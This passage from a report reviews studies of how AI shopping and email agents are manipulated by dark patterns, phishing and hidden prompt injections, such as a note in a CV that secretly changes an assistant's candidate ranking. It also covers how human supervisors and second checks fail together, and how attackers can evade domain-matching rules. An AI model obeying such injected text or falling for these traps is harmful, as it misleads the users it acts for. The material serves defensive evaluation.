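The apparent conflict with the earlier finding about size and reasoning may come from how the two studies score incompetence. DECEPTICON counts an agent that gets lost before reaching the trap as having avoided it, while CAVEAT counts a lost agent as having failed to buy the best product. More ability therefore tends to worsen the score in the first study and improve it in the second. The newer models may also have better judgement, and the scores can't show how much each explanation contributes.

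In a large marketplace, with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, the best model (the largest GPT-5.6 model) bought the best product in 90% of attempts in the neutral version. It did so in none of 50 attempts in the other version, where it stopped on the first page every time. Li, Epperson and colleagues didn't test people, but few shoppers would look through 88 pages, so people might also do very poorly. If they do, an agent that matched human performance would still buy its user the wrong product.

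### Phishing emails

Agents that handle email also face phishing, messages that trick the reader into following a malicious link. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, had 11 models judge 2,000 artificial emails, half of them phishing. He repeated the test with ten versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model.

The wording of these instructions made a large difference. One small model, GPT-4o-mini, let through less than 1% of phishing emails when told to put security first and 97% when told to be efficient. Litvak cites simulated attacks in which about 9–20% of people fell for phishing. Those people saw different messages, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the model's range is wide enough that it could plausibly do much better or much worse than people. A test of human-level resistance would therefore have to cover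 the finished product, including its instructions, and a company would have to repeat the test if it rewrote them.

Instructions that work well in a test can also show an attacker how to evade them. The best instructions had models check whether the sender's address and the link used the same internet domain. With them, models caught up to 93.7% of phishing emails and wrongly blocked 3.8% of legitimate ones. But an attacker can register one domain and use it for both, and the detection rate fell by up to half on such emails. False alarms would also be more common in an ordinary inbox, because real messages often link to other companies' sites, while 98.4% of the legitimate emails in the test had matching domains.

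People's behavior is harder to change than an AI agent's configuration. Litvak cites a study of 12,511 employees in which anti-phishing training had no statistically significant effect on how often they clicked on phishing links.

### Whether a human supervisor helps

A company might accept an easily manipulated agent if a person watches it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of supervision with 22 people and 16 kinds of dark pattern. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised eight by watching recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping counted as an objection.

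Across the 16 kinds of trap, people avoided an average of 72% when working alone and 85% when supervising. The paper states that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. Only about 11 people faced each trap in each condition, so the result for any one trap could be due to chance.

Much of the improvement came from caution. Supervisors often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This avoided traps they hadn't noticed but left the user's task unfinished.

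Operator also contributed to this result. In an earlier test without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 traps and asked the user about the other five: pre-ticked boxes, trick questions, forced disclosure of data, forced registration and hidden information. People working alone did worst on those same five, with only 20–46% avoiding them. These were still the weakest when people supervised Operator, at 25–82%. Operator was therefore passing people the decisions they handled worst, even though asking for help with difficult decisions is sensible.

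Supervisors also tended to look only where the agent looked. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. One went back to the website afterwards and realised they would have chosen a different product. People and agents are also both vulnerable to fine print. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025) tested six agents and 39 people on 234 hostile web pages, and reports that people fell for many of the attacks that worked on agents.

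A supervisor who sees only the agent's answer has even less information for detecting manipulation. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks to do with AI assistants the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed how the assistant ranked job candidates. When the only warning came at the start, 8.6% of people noticed anything unusual. A permanent reminder beside the assistant's answers raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted people when an answer was suspicious raised it to 25.0%. The paper is inconsistent about how many people received each warning, so the exact differences are uncertain.

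Even with the alert, three-quarters of people missed the attack. The alert helped most when the answer was easy to check. Detection rose from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email management task. People who felt confident about spotting problems with AI were no better at detecting the attack. Some who missed it took the warnings as a sign that the system was safe, and trusted the system more.

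### When two checks fail together

A second check helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose an agent and its supervisor each miss 10% of traps. If their failures are independent, 1% of traps (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. If they miss exactly the same traps, 10% get past both, and the supervisor adds no protection.

Most pairs fall in between. With an error consistency of 0.44, as in the earlier example of two observers, both would miss about 5%.

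The figures from SusBench suggest how much this could matter. If its nine kinds of trap were equally common, GPT-5 in Browser Use would fall for 29% of the traps and a person would fall for 31%. If a person checked GPT-5's work and their failures were unrelated, both would miss about 9%. But they are weak against the same kinds of trap. GPT-5 missed 91% of the traps that hid information and people missed 82%, so both would miss about 75% of these even if their failures within that kind were unrelated. Averaging the same calculation over all nine kinds gives 17%, nearly twice the first estimate. That may still be optimistic, because it assumes the person checking examines every page as carefully as someone working alone.

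A less accurate check can therefore be the better choice if it fails independently of the agent. If the agent misses 10% of traps and such a check misses 20%, together they miss only 2%. Two agents could check each other on pop-ups and disguised adverts if one reads the page's code and the other sees only screenshots, because each is better at catching one of those two traps. Both would still miss most hidden information.

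A check can also use the same model if it makes the model look for different evidence. Li, Epperson and colleagues gave the largest GPT-5.6 model a tool that prompted it, before it bought anything, to explain why its search was sufficient and to resolve any missing facts. They also had it write down the user's requirements at the start. On the task with 88 pages of results, its success rate rose from 0% to 80%. Similar advice given as plain instructions raised the rate to only 13.3%.

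Ordinary software could catch some traps by comparing the basket with the request, since an unrequested vase would appear in the order even if no one noticed the box that added it. A spending limit of the kind OpenAI recommends would at least cap the loss from traps that get past every check.
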